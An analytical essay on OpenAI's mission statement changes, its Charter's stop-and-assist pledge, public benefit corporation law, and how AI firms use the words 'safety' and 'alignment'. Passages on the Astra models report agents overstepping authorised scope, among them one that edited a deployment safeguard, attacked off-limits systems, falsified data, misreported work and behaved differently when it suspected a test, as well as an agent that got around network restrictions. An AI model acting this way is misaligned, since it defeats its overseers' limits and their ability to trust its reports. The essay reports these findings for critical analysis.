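OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015, and US nonprofits of its kind state their mission on a yearly tax return called Form 990. The US tax authority, the IRS, can use that statement to judge whether an organisation still deserves its tax exemption (Willison, 2026, *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*). Altman signed the returns for 2023 and 2024 under penalties of perjury. The word "safely" was in the 2023 mission line but not the 2024 one, and some critics took the change as a sign that OpenAI now cared more about profit.

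### Nine tax returns

Willison compared the mission lines from 2016 to 2024. The table shows what changed.

| Tax year | What OpenAI was working on | "Safe" or "safely" | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2017 | "Digital intelligence" | "Help the world build safe AI technology" | Yes | Includes a wish to "openly share our plans and capabilities" |
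| 2018–2019 | The same | The same | Yes | Drops the line about openness |
| 2020 | The same | The same | Yes | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity" |
| 2021 | "General-purpose artificial intelligence" | "Develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Yes | OpenAI will build the technology itself |
| 2022–2023 | The same | The same, plus AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Yes | None of substance |
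| 2024 | "Artificial general intelligence" | Neither | No | A single sentence; drops the aim of spreading benefits "as widely and evenly" as possible |

OpenAI's 2024 mission line doesn't mention safety, so the main point of Gioino's (2026) Fortune article, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, is correct. But Gioino also wrote that "safely" had been in every earlier filing. In the texts printed below the article, "safely" is in only two of the eight earlier returns, those for 2022 and 2023, although "safe" is in all eight. There were also six versions of the statement, which makes five changes, not the six in the title.

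OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 still mentions safety in its section on activities, which refers to AI "that safely benefits humanity" and describes the Safety and Security Committee that the board set up in May 2024. Altman signed the return on 17 November 2025, three weeks after OpenAI completed its restructuring. The new mission line therefore dates from after the restructuring, although the return covers 2024.

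Deleting the phrase about financial return made OpenAI's tax filing more accurate, because the phrase had stopped describing the whole enterprise long before. OpenAI created a for-profit arm and took Microsoft's first investment in 2019, but the phrase stayed in five more filings. In the filing for 2023, it appears on the same page as a list of achievements by "the OpenAI for-profit entities".

Two other deletions got less attention, although outsiders could have checked those promises more easily than "safe". OpenAI dropped its aim of sharing its plans and capabilities from the return for 2018, and anyone can see whether a company does that. In 2024 it dropped the aim of distributing the benefits evenly, which economists have standard ways to measure. AGI could benefit "all of humanity" even if most people gained a few dollars and a handful gained billions.

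### Ebrahim's objection and OpenAI's answer

According to Gioino, the first person to notice the 2024 change was Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University. He argues that it shows OpenAI putting profits above the safety of its products, and that the boards of the nonprofit and the company will be hard to hold accountable for safety if neither organization's mission includes it. OpenAI was under pressure from investors, who put in \$6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would have turned the money into debt if the company had not restructured.

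In the explanation Gioino quotes, OpenAI said it had "rephrased" its mission and that the words had changed "to serve the same goal". It also planned to pursue the mission mainly by trying to build safe AGI.

The dates support OpenAI on the wording. Apart from the definition of AGI, the 2024 mission line matches the opening sentence of the mission in OpenAI's Charter of April 2018. For more than six years, OpenAI gave the public and the IRS different mission statements, and in 2025 it copied the public version onto the tax form. The deletion is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI's priorities changed that year.

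But the next sentence of the Charter, which the form leaves out, commits OpenAI to trying to build "safe and beneficial AGI". There was room for it, since the earlier statement had been two sentences long. It may have been left out for tidiness, but the omission was odd for a company whose restructuring had just drawn a year of questions about safety.

Ebrahim's argument about accountability doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, "including through the safe development and distribution of such technology". This partly answers the argument, because the state's attorney general, who can take OpenAI's nonprofit to court, already treats safety as part of that mission.

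### The Charter's promises

The Charter contains more than the mission. The table puts its main promises through the four questions about operational content.

| Promise | What is measured? | What level counts? | Who decides? | What follows? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all, and avoid uses that "unduly concentrate power" | Open | "Unduly" | Open | Open |
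| Minimise conflicts of interest | Conflicts among staff and stakeholders | Those that "could compromise broad benefit" | Open | Open |
| Do the research needed to make AGI safe | Research | Whatever is "required" | Open | Open |
| Stay on the cutting edge of AI capabilities | Performance of models | Near the top | Anyone who can read test results | Open |
| Provide public goods, such as published research | What OpenAI publishes | "Most" research in 2018, less later | Anyone | Open |
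| Stop competing with a careful project that is close to AGI, and help it | The project's chance of success | Typically better than even within two years | Open | OpenAI stops competing and starts helping |

Only the last promise has a stated consequence, and keeping it would require OpenAI to give up the most. The promise to stay on the cutting edge is one of the easiest to check, but it works against the last one, because a company that has to lead in capabilities is badly placed to judge when it should stop trying to lead.

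To qualify, a rival must be "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" as well as ahead of OpenAI and close to AGI. The better-than-even chance of "success" is only an example of a trigger, and OpenAI planned to settle the details in case-by-case agreements.

Suppose first that "success" means building AGI before anyone else. Let $q_i$ be the probability that laboratory $i$ is the first to build AGI and does so within two years. Only one laboratory can be first, so

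$$\sum_i q_i \le 1.$$

If two laboratories are evenly matched, neither can have more than a 50 per cent chance of building AGI first, and with four the limit is 25 per cent each. No rival would reach the threshold even if everyone were certain that AGI was a year away. OpenAI said it made the pledge because it feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", but on this reading the pledge takes effect only when one rival is well ahead.

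The other reading is that a rival needs only a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, whether or not it would be first. All four laboratories could then meet that condition at once, and OpenAI would be committed to helping three companies that were still competing with one another.

Anthropic is probably the best candidate for having met the condition. When it gave the White House its forecast for powerful AI, the predicted date was less than two years away. On the second reading, someone who believed that forecast and counted powerful AI as AGI could have argued that the timing condition was met. But Anthropic forecast when such systems would exist and did not give odds that it would build one itself.

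OpenAI could also argue that Anthropic isn't careful enough. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of former OpenAI staff and legal advocates who opposed the restructuring, notes that Anthropic's models, too, broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic could make the same complaint about OpenAI. If Brockman is right that AGI arrived with Astra, no rival can now build it first, so the pledge has lapsed without ever applying.

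OpenAI hasn't published any procedure for estimating a rival's chances or for deciding whether a rival is value-aligned, so in practice only OpenAI could declare that the condition was met. The pledge would still embarrass OpenAI if it kept racing against a careful rival that was several years ahead. In 2023 OpenAI cited the pledge, a cap on investors' returns, and a governing nonprofit that could override for-profit interests as the three features of its structure that gave it good incentives. In the 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit lost its right to all profits above the cap and kept only part of its control.

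### New principles beside the old ones

The principles that Altman published in April 2026 have five headings: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. They do not include the pledge. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* called the new attitude to competition a 180-degree shift.

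Those readings go a little too far, because OpenAI did not withdraw the Charter. It was still on OpenAI's website in late June, and the agreement with California requires the company to publish it. But OpenAI's public policy agenda of 3 June names only the five new principles, not the Charter's four, as the guide to its work (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI therefore has two sets of principles, and only the older one contains the pledge. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI whether it still stood by the pledge and what it had done to prepare.

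Under "adaptability", Altman promised to be open about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he did not say that the pledge was missing or explain why. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* interprets the "adaptability" heading as reserving the right to change course.

The new text comes closest to the pledge where it says OpenAI expects that, before "proceeding further", it will sometimes have to work with governments and other AGI projects until they have "sufficiently solved" serious safety problems. This implies a pause, but Altman didn't say what would count as sufficient or who would decide. He added that OpenAI might one day have to give up some empowerment for more resilience, which at least admits that its principles can conflict.

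OpenAI has also changed how it describes competition. In OpenAI's 30 November essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman wrote that competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power. The Charter warned about races in the late stage of AGI development, so someone could hold both views about different periods. That is harder for Brockman, who thinks AGI is already here. The essay may still serve some of the pledge's purpose, because limits on superintelligence would slow every developer, whereas under the pledge only OpenAI would have given way.

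### Anthropic, Google and xAI

Anthropic describes its mission as ensuring that the world safely makes the transition through transformative AI. "Safely" here applies to what the whole world does, which no company controls. In its founding certificate, the company commits to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. "Responsibly" describes the company's own conduct, so a court could apply it more easily, though the court would have to choose a standard.

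Google DeepMind's mission is nearly the same: to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity. Readers can therefore learn little about a company's legal structure from this wording.

The mission Musk gave xAI in 2023, to understand the true nature of the universe, mentions neither safety nor benefit. He argued at the time that a curious AI would want to preserve humanity because a universe with people in it is more interesting. That is a prediction about how an AI will behave, and it doesn't commit xAI to any particular conduct.

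Google made a firmer promise in its AI Principles, published in June 2018 after employees protested against a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage. The principles included a list of applications that Google would not pursue, such as surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and weapons. In February 2025 Hassabis and James Manyika, another senior executive, announced a new version without the list. Google instead promised appropriate human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

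Suppose Google had signed a contract to guide missiles. In 2019 a journalist with a copy of the contract could have shown that Google had broken its word. Since 2025 Google could reply that an officer approves each launch and that the laws of war permit it. (The old list had soft spots too. For technology with a risk of general harm, Google promised to go ahead only where it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.)

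By this measure, Google's revision removed more than OpenAI's did, because outsiders could see from Google's list what the company would refuse to do, which they never could from OpenAI's word "safely." Google's defenders find the reason Hassabis and Manyika gave respectable. They wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together on national security.

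### What the law adds

A company's mission has little legal force if it appears only in advertising, though laws against deceiving customers and investors still apply. It can have more if it is written into the company's founding documents, depending on the type of organisation.

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both Delaware public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies that name a public benefit in their certificates of incorporation. A PBC's directors must balance that benefit against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of the people the company's conduct affects. They have wide discretion, because a balancing decision is safe from challenge if the directors were informed, had no personal stake, and chose something that someone of sound judgment would approve.

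Only shareholders who together own at least 2 per cent of the company can sue over the balance, not members of the public. When OpenAI restructured, the nonprofit's 26 per cent was worth about \$130 billion, so a 2 per cent stake was worth about \$10 billion. For a listed company, shares worth \$2 million are enough, so a stock market listing would make OpenAI much easier to sue. But the people most likely to sue would be investors who wanted higher profits.

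Nonprofit law is stricter because the mission comes first and a public official can enforce it. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". OpenAI's first plan, in December 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business, and with it most of the state attorneys general's authority over the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, objected, and OpenAI changed the plan.

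The terms are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and a parallel Delaware statement. The most important are these:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, alone appoints the PBC's directors and can remove them.
- The PBC has the same mission as the nonprofit and uses the Charter's principles to pursue it.
- On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
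- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The PBC must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

California can take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't end the agreement without the attorney general's consent. This largely addresses Ebrahim's worry about accountability, because a binding agreement now covers safety even though the mission statement doesn't mention it.

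The stop-and-assist pledge is less secure. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) welcomed the return of the Charter but pointed out that the pledge would have to be in the PBC's certificate to bind the company legally, and it isn't. An attorney general could still argue that a company ignoring the pledge was not applying the Charter's principles, but would first have to prove that the pledge's conditions had been met.

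The rule about considering only the mission also has a weakness, because a loosely worded mission lets directors bring most commercial reasons back in. Suppose the directors could delay a model by a month for more testing, at a cost of \$3 billion in sales. Under the rule, they could not count the \$3 billion as a loss to shareholders. They could still count it as lost funding for the computing power OpenAI needs to fulfil its mission, since OpenAI anticipates in its Charter that it will need "substantial resources" and says it must stay on the cutting edge. They could also argue that a delay keeps the benefits of AI from people who need them.

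The Foundation also has a financial reason to favor speed. Not For Private Gain notes that the Foundation will receive extra shares if the PBC's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, to about \$5 trillion or more.

### The first year under the agreements

When the restructuring went through, Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted him alongside Jennings's assurances. KPBS (2025) reported that OpenAI did not respond when the news organisation CalMatters asked for details of how the company would keep the Foundation independent.

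Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, has since testified in Musk's case that the committee formally requested delays to two models and met no resistance. He said its questions had held up other releases too. Outsiders don't know which two models were involved or what worried the committee, but the delays show that its power is not entirely illusory.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a harder test. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June and advised that stopping it "was not required". The group could not find out whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings. The committee's best-known power would not have helped, because the models attacked during an internal test, before any release. The committee also has a broader power to review how OpenAI develops models, but the September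 2024 board resolution that defines this power is not public. OpenAI also hasn't published how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders can't tell which decisions the mission-only rule covers.

The committee's members are part-time directors, and the group found no sign that the committee had its own staff to help oversee the PBC. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the investigation of the attack.

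On 9 September, ahead of California's late-October deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, as its second director who does not also sit on the PBC's board. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a set of grades that critics published after the agreement's first year, objects that nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still serve on both boards. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirement for nonprofit control "but not the intent".

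Christiano had earlier been one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, Anthropic's answer to the same problem. Anthropic said in 2023 that the trustees have no financial stake in the company and hold a special class of shares that lets them choose some of its directors, eventually a majority. This gives them a separation from the people they oversee that the Foundation mostly lacks. But a large enough majority of shareholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. OpenAI's shareholders can't change its agreements with the attorneys general that way, although they can remove up to a third of the PBC's directors in a year by a two-thirds vote.

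The difference comes from the companies' histories. OpenAI started as a charity, so two states could bargain over its mission when it wanted to restructure. Anthropic was a PBC from the start and designed its own safeguard. xAI also began as a benefit corporation, in Nevada, but gave up that status by May 2024, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding purpose. DeepMind belongs to Google, so Alphabet's management decides how far to honor DeepMind's promise to benefit humanity. In 2021 Google turned down the DeepMind founders' request for a more independent legal structure, according to The Wall Street Journal.

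## What do executives mean by "safety" and "alignment"?

Because OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, a lot depends on what they count as a safety question. Executives, and the documents their companies publish, use the word "safety" in at least five ways:

- Preventing catastrophe. The extinction statement of 30 May 2023, which the Center for AI Safety published and Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed, began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority".
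- Stopping misuse. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version dated 27 October of its public document on how its models should behave, the company ruled out helping with "critical and high severity harms" such as terrorism and mass surveillance.
- Protecting users from harmful output. In December 2025 OpenAI put the safety of users aged 13 to 17 above its other objectives, according to Mint's *New OpenAI model spec puts teen protection ahead of helpfulness*. On 3 September 2026, in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company wrote that Astra applied "age-appropriate safety boundaries" more consistently than its predecessor.
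- Cybersecurity. In the same overview, OpenAI warned that Astra "can find previously unknown security flaws" if it has the right tools and access.
- Learning from gradual release. In its 2025 text on safety and alignment, OpenAI wrote that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

OpenAI also gave a general definition in that text, "the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones". *Hello World*, a post on its alignment researchers' blog, repeats it. All five meanings fit this definition because each is a way to reduce some bad effect. But the definition also makes AI's good effects part of safety. In ordinary speech, a car that never leaves the garage is perfectly safe. By OpenAI's definition, it is only half of the way there, because it takes nobody anywhere. A company that uses the word this way can count a long delay as harmful to safety.

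A model can also be safe in one of the five senses and dangerous in another. Astra was the most dangerous model OpenAI had released by the company's own cyber scale, yet OpenAI called it "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios". The cyber rating is about what the model can do, while the safety claim is mostly about how it answers people whose requests hint at violence or self-harm. Both can be true, and OpenAI published them on the same page, but someone who reads only one will get the wrong impression.

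### Aligned with what?

The usual definition of alignment doesn't specify whose intentions a model should follow, and OpenAI has given at least four answers. Travis LaCroix and colleagues have studied AI terms with this kind of double meaning.

In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI wrote that it wanted models "aligned with the needs of users and developers". A few paragraphs later, it wrote that it was training them "to align to the principles in the Model Spec". Customers judge whether a model is aligned in the first sense, and OpenAI judges in the second. The two senses usually agree, because following customers' instructions is one of the principles, but they conflict when a customer asks for something that OpenAI forbids.

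A third answer is alignment with public opinion. For *Collective alignment* (27 August 2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide on how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec. The company wrote that AI should reflect "the wide range of values and priorities" of the people it serves. Respondents largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI changed some of the parts they disagreed with.

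Altman gave the broadest answer in The Gentle Singularity (June 2025). He wrote that solving the alignment problem means getting AI to act towards "what we collectively really want over the long-term". His example of misaligned AI was the social media feed, which keeps people scrolling by exploiting short-term preferences that people would override if they thought about it.

The example is a good test of the other three answers. A feed that keeps people scrolling does what its owner built it to do, and it would comply perfectly with a published specification that told it to maximise viewing time. It also seems to give users what they ask for, if clicks count as asking. A survey might catch the problem, since many people say they spend too long on their phones. But the feed clearly fails only when judged by what its users would want on reflection. Similarly, a chatbot could follow every rule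 in the Model Spec and still be misaligned in Altman's sense if the rules were bad.

OpenAI has since told its models not to aim at Altman's goal directly. In *Our approach to the Model Spec* (25 March 2026), the company wrote that benefiting humanity is its own goal and "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Models should instead follow the chain of command, which ranks OpenAI's rules above developers' instructions and developers' instructions above users'. OpenAI argued that if a model obeyed only instructions it considered good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

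That worry is sensible and compatible with Altman's essay if one reads the essay as a hope for the whole system of people, rules and machines. But that hope then depends on whether the rules serve humanity. The 2025 Model Spec lists protecting OpenAI from "legal and reputational harm" as one of the goals behind them.

### Changes of meaning inside one document

In its 2025 text on safety and alignment, OpenAI described misaligned AI as AI whose behaviour is "not in line with relevant human values, instructions, goals, or intent". Suppose a restaurant owner tells a chatbot to write fifty fake reviews. Writing them would go against common values, and refusing would go against its instructions, so read literally, the definition makes both responses misaligned. Avoiding this result depends on which values and instructions count as "relevant", and OpenAI did not specify who decides that.

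Later in the same text, OpenAI wrote that society should set "broad bounds" on what AI may do. It then wanted models to follow written policies, and after that to fit the norms of "the communities they serve", which may disagree with society at large. In a passage on research methods, it proposed to improve alignment by optimising directly for "robustness and reliability". By then the text has moved from AI that might "undermine human control" to something close to ordinary product quality. Reliability matters for control, but a reliable system can still cause harm.

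Critics disagreed about how much this mattered. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi disputed the company's assumptions but thought it had laid out its thinking "crisply and in excellent detail". A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, objected in *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* to both OpenAI's strategy and how the company communicated it, and found the two objections hard to separate.

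The Model Spec also uses "misaligned" in different senses. Its 2025 list of risks began with "misaligned goals". OpenAI's example was an assistant that deletes all of a user's files when asked to "clean up my desktop", so a simple misunderstanding counts as misalignment. An instruction can also be "misaligned" if it conflicts with a higher-ranking one.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that faithfulness to intent is the foundation, and that a model should understand what people intend and value instead of just following instructions literally. The revised spec no longer lists "misaligned goals" as a risk. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the new categories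 are manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions. These categories make it clearer who is at fault, but they no longer separate a model that pursues the wrong goal from one that pursues the right goal badly, a distinction thezvi would have kept.

OpenAI tried to limit how far a model may go in guessing what people want. It wrote that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example in which the model books a business trip to London. The model must agree with the user beforehand on a budget of up to \$4,000 and a 24-hour deadline, and it may not exceed either limit even if that would serve the user's interests. In another example, a user wants a \$150 airline fee cancelled by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for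 bereaved passengers, but the model may not invent a death in the family.

The revision loosened some rules and tightened others. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that controlling side effects became a user-level principle and that OpenAI added explicit guidance on supporting human oversight. According to thezvi, controlling side effects used to be a root-level rule, which no user could override. Users can now explicitly set it aside, but OpenAI also added a root-level rule that a model must treat side effects as real even when its task looks like a simulation or a test, unless explicitly told otherwise.

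CNA thought OpenAI's new Spec echoed Anthropic's approach of training models on a written "constitution". thezvi thought the two companies' approaches had, if anything, moved further apart, because OpenAI's principles are rules of action while Anthropic's constitution emphasises character and virtue. If he is right, OpenAI considers a model aligned when it behaves as directed, and Anthropic when it has a good character. He found the old and new versions of the Spec similar in substance overall.

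### Safety frameworks

Executives have made firmer commitments in their companies' safety frameworks. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, the company tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it could make existing routes to such harm easier, and must then have safeguards in place before release. It rates a model "Critical" if it could open up new routes, and must then have safeguards during development too.

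Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical in cybersecurity, shows what the higher level adds. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's technical report on the model, reports that the company encrypted the saved versions of Astra and monitored every internal use in which it could operate tools. The monitoring system alerted staff who could stop a job, and OpenAI paused any work that did not yet comply. A whistleblower could show that OpenAI had broken the monitoring rule by finding a single unmonitored Astra agent, but no comparable fact would show that the company had stopped caring about "safety" in general.

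The framework covers only part of what people mean by safety. A chatbot can be far below "High" in every category and still encourage a teenager to starve herself. The levels also don't measure alignment, because they depend on what a model can do, regardless of what it tends to do.

Precise terms can change as well. OpenAI's first version of the framework, from December 2023, also tracked persuasion, and the 2025 revision dropped it. Anthropic made a larger change. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, ranks models by AI Safety Levels, which are based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level requires certain safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause training of more powerful models if its models advanced faster than the safeguards.

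In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped this pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

There is a reasonable argument for the change. If one careful company stops while the others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence over how the technology develops. But a promise to stop matters most when stopping would hurt the company, as it would in a close race. Anthropic's new condition excludes that case, since the company might pause only when it is far ahead. OpenAI's Charter has a similar gap, because on one reading its pledge to stop competing applies only when a rival is well ahead. On that reading, neither company has promised to stop when the two are level.

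Seven months later, Amodei promised the UN to slow down as much as necessary, which was close to the pledge his company had just given up. Listeners could compare the two only because the old pledge was specific.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", or in how it reported its work to the user. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) adds that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done.

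Here "alignment" meant keeping to the limits a user had authorised and being honest about the result, not serving humanity's long-term interest. Nothing in Jain's explanation concerned catastrophe. The headlines about "safety concerns" were easy to misread because three days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that an agent in training had got around its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* notes that the agent was a different model.

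The press reports gave no scores for GPT-6.1 Astra and did not name the tests. The system card for the original Astra, published less than four weeks earlier, shows what OpenAI measures under these headings. The table gives the share of cases in which each model misbehaved.

| Behaviour tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round an automatic reviewer that had blocked an action | 5% | 0% |
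| Looking for a way past a warning or an access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacking an off-limits system during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Causing harm such as unauthorised payments or data leaks in office software | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Doing something a reasonable user would strongly object to, in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

OpenAI also tested honesty. Sol misreported its work on coding tasks four times as often as Astra. It also failed to report a broken search tool ten times as often as Astra did.

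One flagged case from the simulated coding work shows that OpenAI used alignment to mean more than trying to do what the user asks. A user asked Astra to make emergency changes and deploy them from an unreviewed branch of the code. A safeguard allowed deployment only from the main branch, so Astra edited the safeguard to make an exception. OpenAI's monitor gave the case its second-highest severity level, even though Astra was trying to do what the user had asked.

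Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and avoiding what OpenAI calls "model laziness", where the model gives up on a hard task. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Suppose an agent meets 100 obstacles, and the user would want it to get past 60 of them but meant the other 40 as limits. An agent that always pushes through does what the user wanted 60 times and oversteps 40 times, while one that always stops does what the user wanted 40 times and never oversteps. If alignment is "the degree to which an AI system acts on human intent", as Mint explains it, the agent that always pushes through is better aligned, though it is worse by the standard Jain applied.

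An agent could avoid both kinds of mistake by asking, but that would mean 100 interruptions. OpenAI already gives its agents a policy on when to ask for approval, for example before certain purchases. The policy cut Sol's rate of harmful outcomes in office software from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent, and Astra's from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent. But GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes continued without asking.

Tests that use the same meaning of "aligned" can still rank the same models differently. OpenAI called Astra "better aligned" than Sol because Astra stayed within its authorised scope more often. The UK government's AI Security Institute also tested whether Astra stayed in scope, using simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly.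 Mint reports that the institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out such attacks.

Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI systems, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, against 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it might be under evaluation in 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on the setting, so Apollo did not regard the low rates as substantial evidence about the model's alignment. At the launch, OpenAI called Astra the most aligned model in the world, but the alignment section of Astra's system card compares it only with OpenAI's own models.

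Jain's "bar" therefore has three of the four parts of operational content: a measure (scope and honesty), a judge (OpenAI itself) and a consequence (OpenAI gave up a release). OpenAI did not publish the fourth part, the level. The level can't have been zero failures, because OpenAI had released the original Astra with a 19 per cent failure rate on warnings, in a test it described as mostly low-stakes.

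On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the release notes, which list better results on demanding tasks and fewer output tokens but don't mention scope or honesty. Customers can't tell from them whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra missed or whether OpenAI had lowered it.

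## How can vague words serve a speaker, and do they mislead listeners?

OpenAI has never published a threshold for alignment, so it alone decides whether a model is aligned enough to release. Philosophers, economists and organisation scholars have described several ways a speaker can gain from leaving a word this vague, but they disagree about whether the listener has to be misled for the speaker to gain.

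### A slogan for people who disagree

In *Ambiguity as Strategy in Organizational Communication* (1984), the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg disputed the standard advice that managers should always be clear. He argued that ambiguous wording helps leaders in three ways. People with different aims can unite behind it, because each reads their own aim into it. The organisation can change its goals without openly abandoning the old ones. Leaders can also deny having promised anything specific, because nobody can prove that they did.

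OpenAI's mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity is vague enough that researchers who feared extinction and investors who wanted returns could both support it. The opening sentence of the mission in its Charter stayed the same while the company went from publishing most of its research to selling access to its models. When critics noticed that OpenAI had dropped "safely" from the mission statement in its tax return, the company could answer that the new wording served the same goal.

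Eisenberg wasn't accusing anyone. Hospital staff can work well together under a motto like "patients first" even if the surgeons and the accountants would apply it differently, and a director who insisted on settling the difference might only start a fight. The vagueness hurts outsiders who have to rely on the words. Someone who gave OpenAI money in 2016 could not tell from its mission what it would never spend the money on.

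### A familiar word with a narrow definition

LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) are more critical in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*. Polysemy, where one word has several related meanings, is normal and usually harmless. They call it strategic when a speaker benefits from the overlap, and they coined "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", for a form of strategic polysemy that they find throughout AI.

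The process starts when researchers give an everyday word a narrow technical definition. Outsiders who don't know the definition hear the everyday meaning, and their excitement brings attention and money. If someone objects that the machine doesn't do what the word suggests, the researchers fall back on the technical definition. "Alignment" is one of the paper's examples. In public it suggests moral harmony between machines and people, but engineers usually measure something much narrower, such as how well a model's answers match the preferences of the people who rated them.

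OpenAI claimed that Astra was the most aligned model in the world. Someone new to the field could take this to mean that Astra shares human values, but the tests behind the claim mostly measured narrower things, such as whether it stayed within authorised limits. Few listeners would know the technical meanings of such words. When YouGov asked Americans in April 2026 what "LLM" stands for, only 34 per cent of them, and only 41 per cent of daily AI users, correctly chose "large language model".

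LaCroix and his co-authors hold speakers responsible for the misreading because it is foreseeable, and they don't accept a caveat as an excuse. They don't claim that speakers intend to deceive. They point to an influential paper on getting models to write out intermediate steps before answering, which has "Elicits Reasoning" in its title but leaves open whether a model that does this is really reasoning.

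This argument depends on what listeners believe. LaCroix and colleagues describe the misreading as "virtually guaranteed", but they analyse texts and don't test readers. Their suggested replacements are also less neutral than they look. For "superintelligence" they offer "speculative (non-existent) scaling trajectory", which is a verdict on whether it will ever exist. A reader would learn more from Bostrom's definition. For "agent" they suggest a model wrapped in a control loop with memory and tools, which is accurate, but after a break-in a security team also needs to know that the software can choose its next step without asking anyone.

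### The castle with two parts

The philosopher Nicholas Shackel described a similar retreat in *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology* (2005). Some medieval castles had a pleasant courtyard, the bailey, that was hard to defend, and a cramped tower on a mound, the motte, that was easy to defend. A motte-and-bailey arguer makes an attractive claim he can't defend, retreats to a dull one he can defend when challenged, and returns to the attractive one when the critics leave.

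Huang's 2026 remarks about AGI look like an example of this. In March he said that it had been achieved, in August he said this was true only "for many tasks", and on 6 September he said without qualification that it had arrived. But OpenAI had released Astra three days earlier, so he may have changed his mind. A critic who accuses someone of this tactic has to show that nothing relevant happened between the weaker claim and the return to the stronger one.

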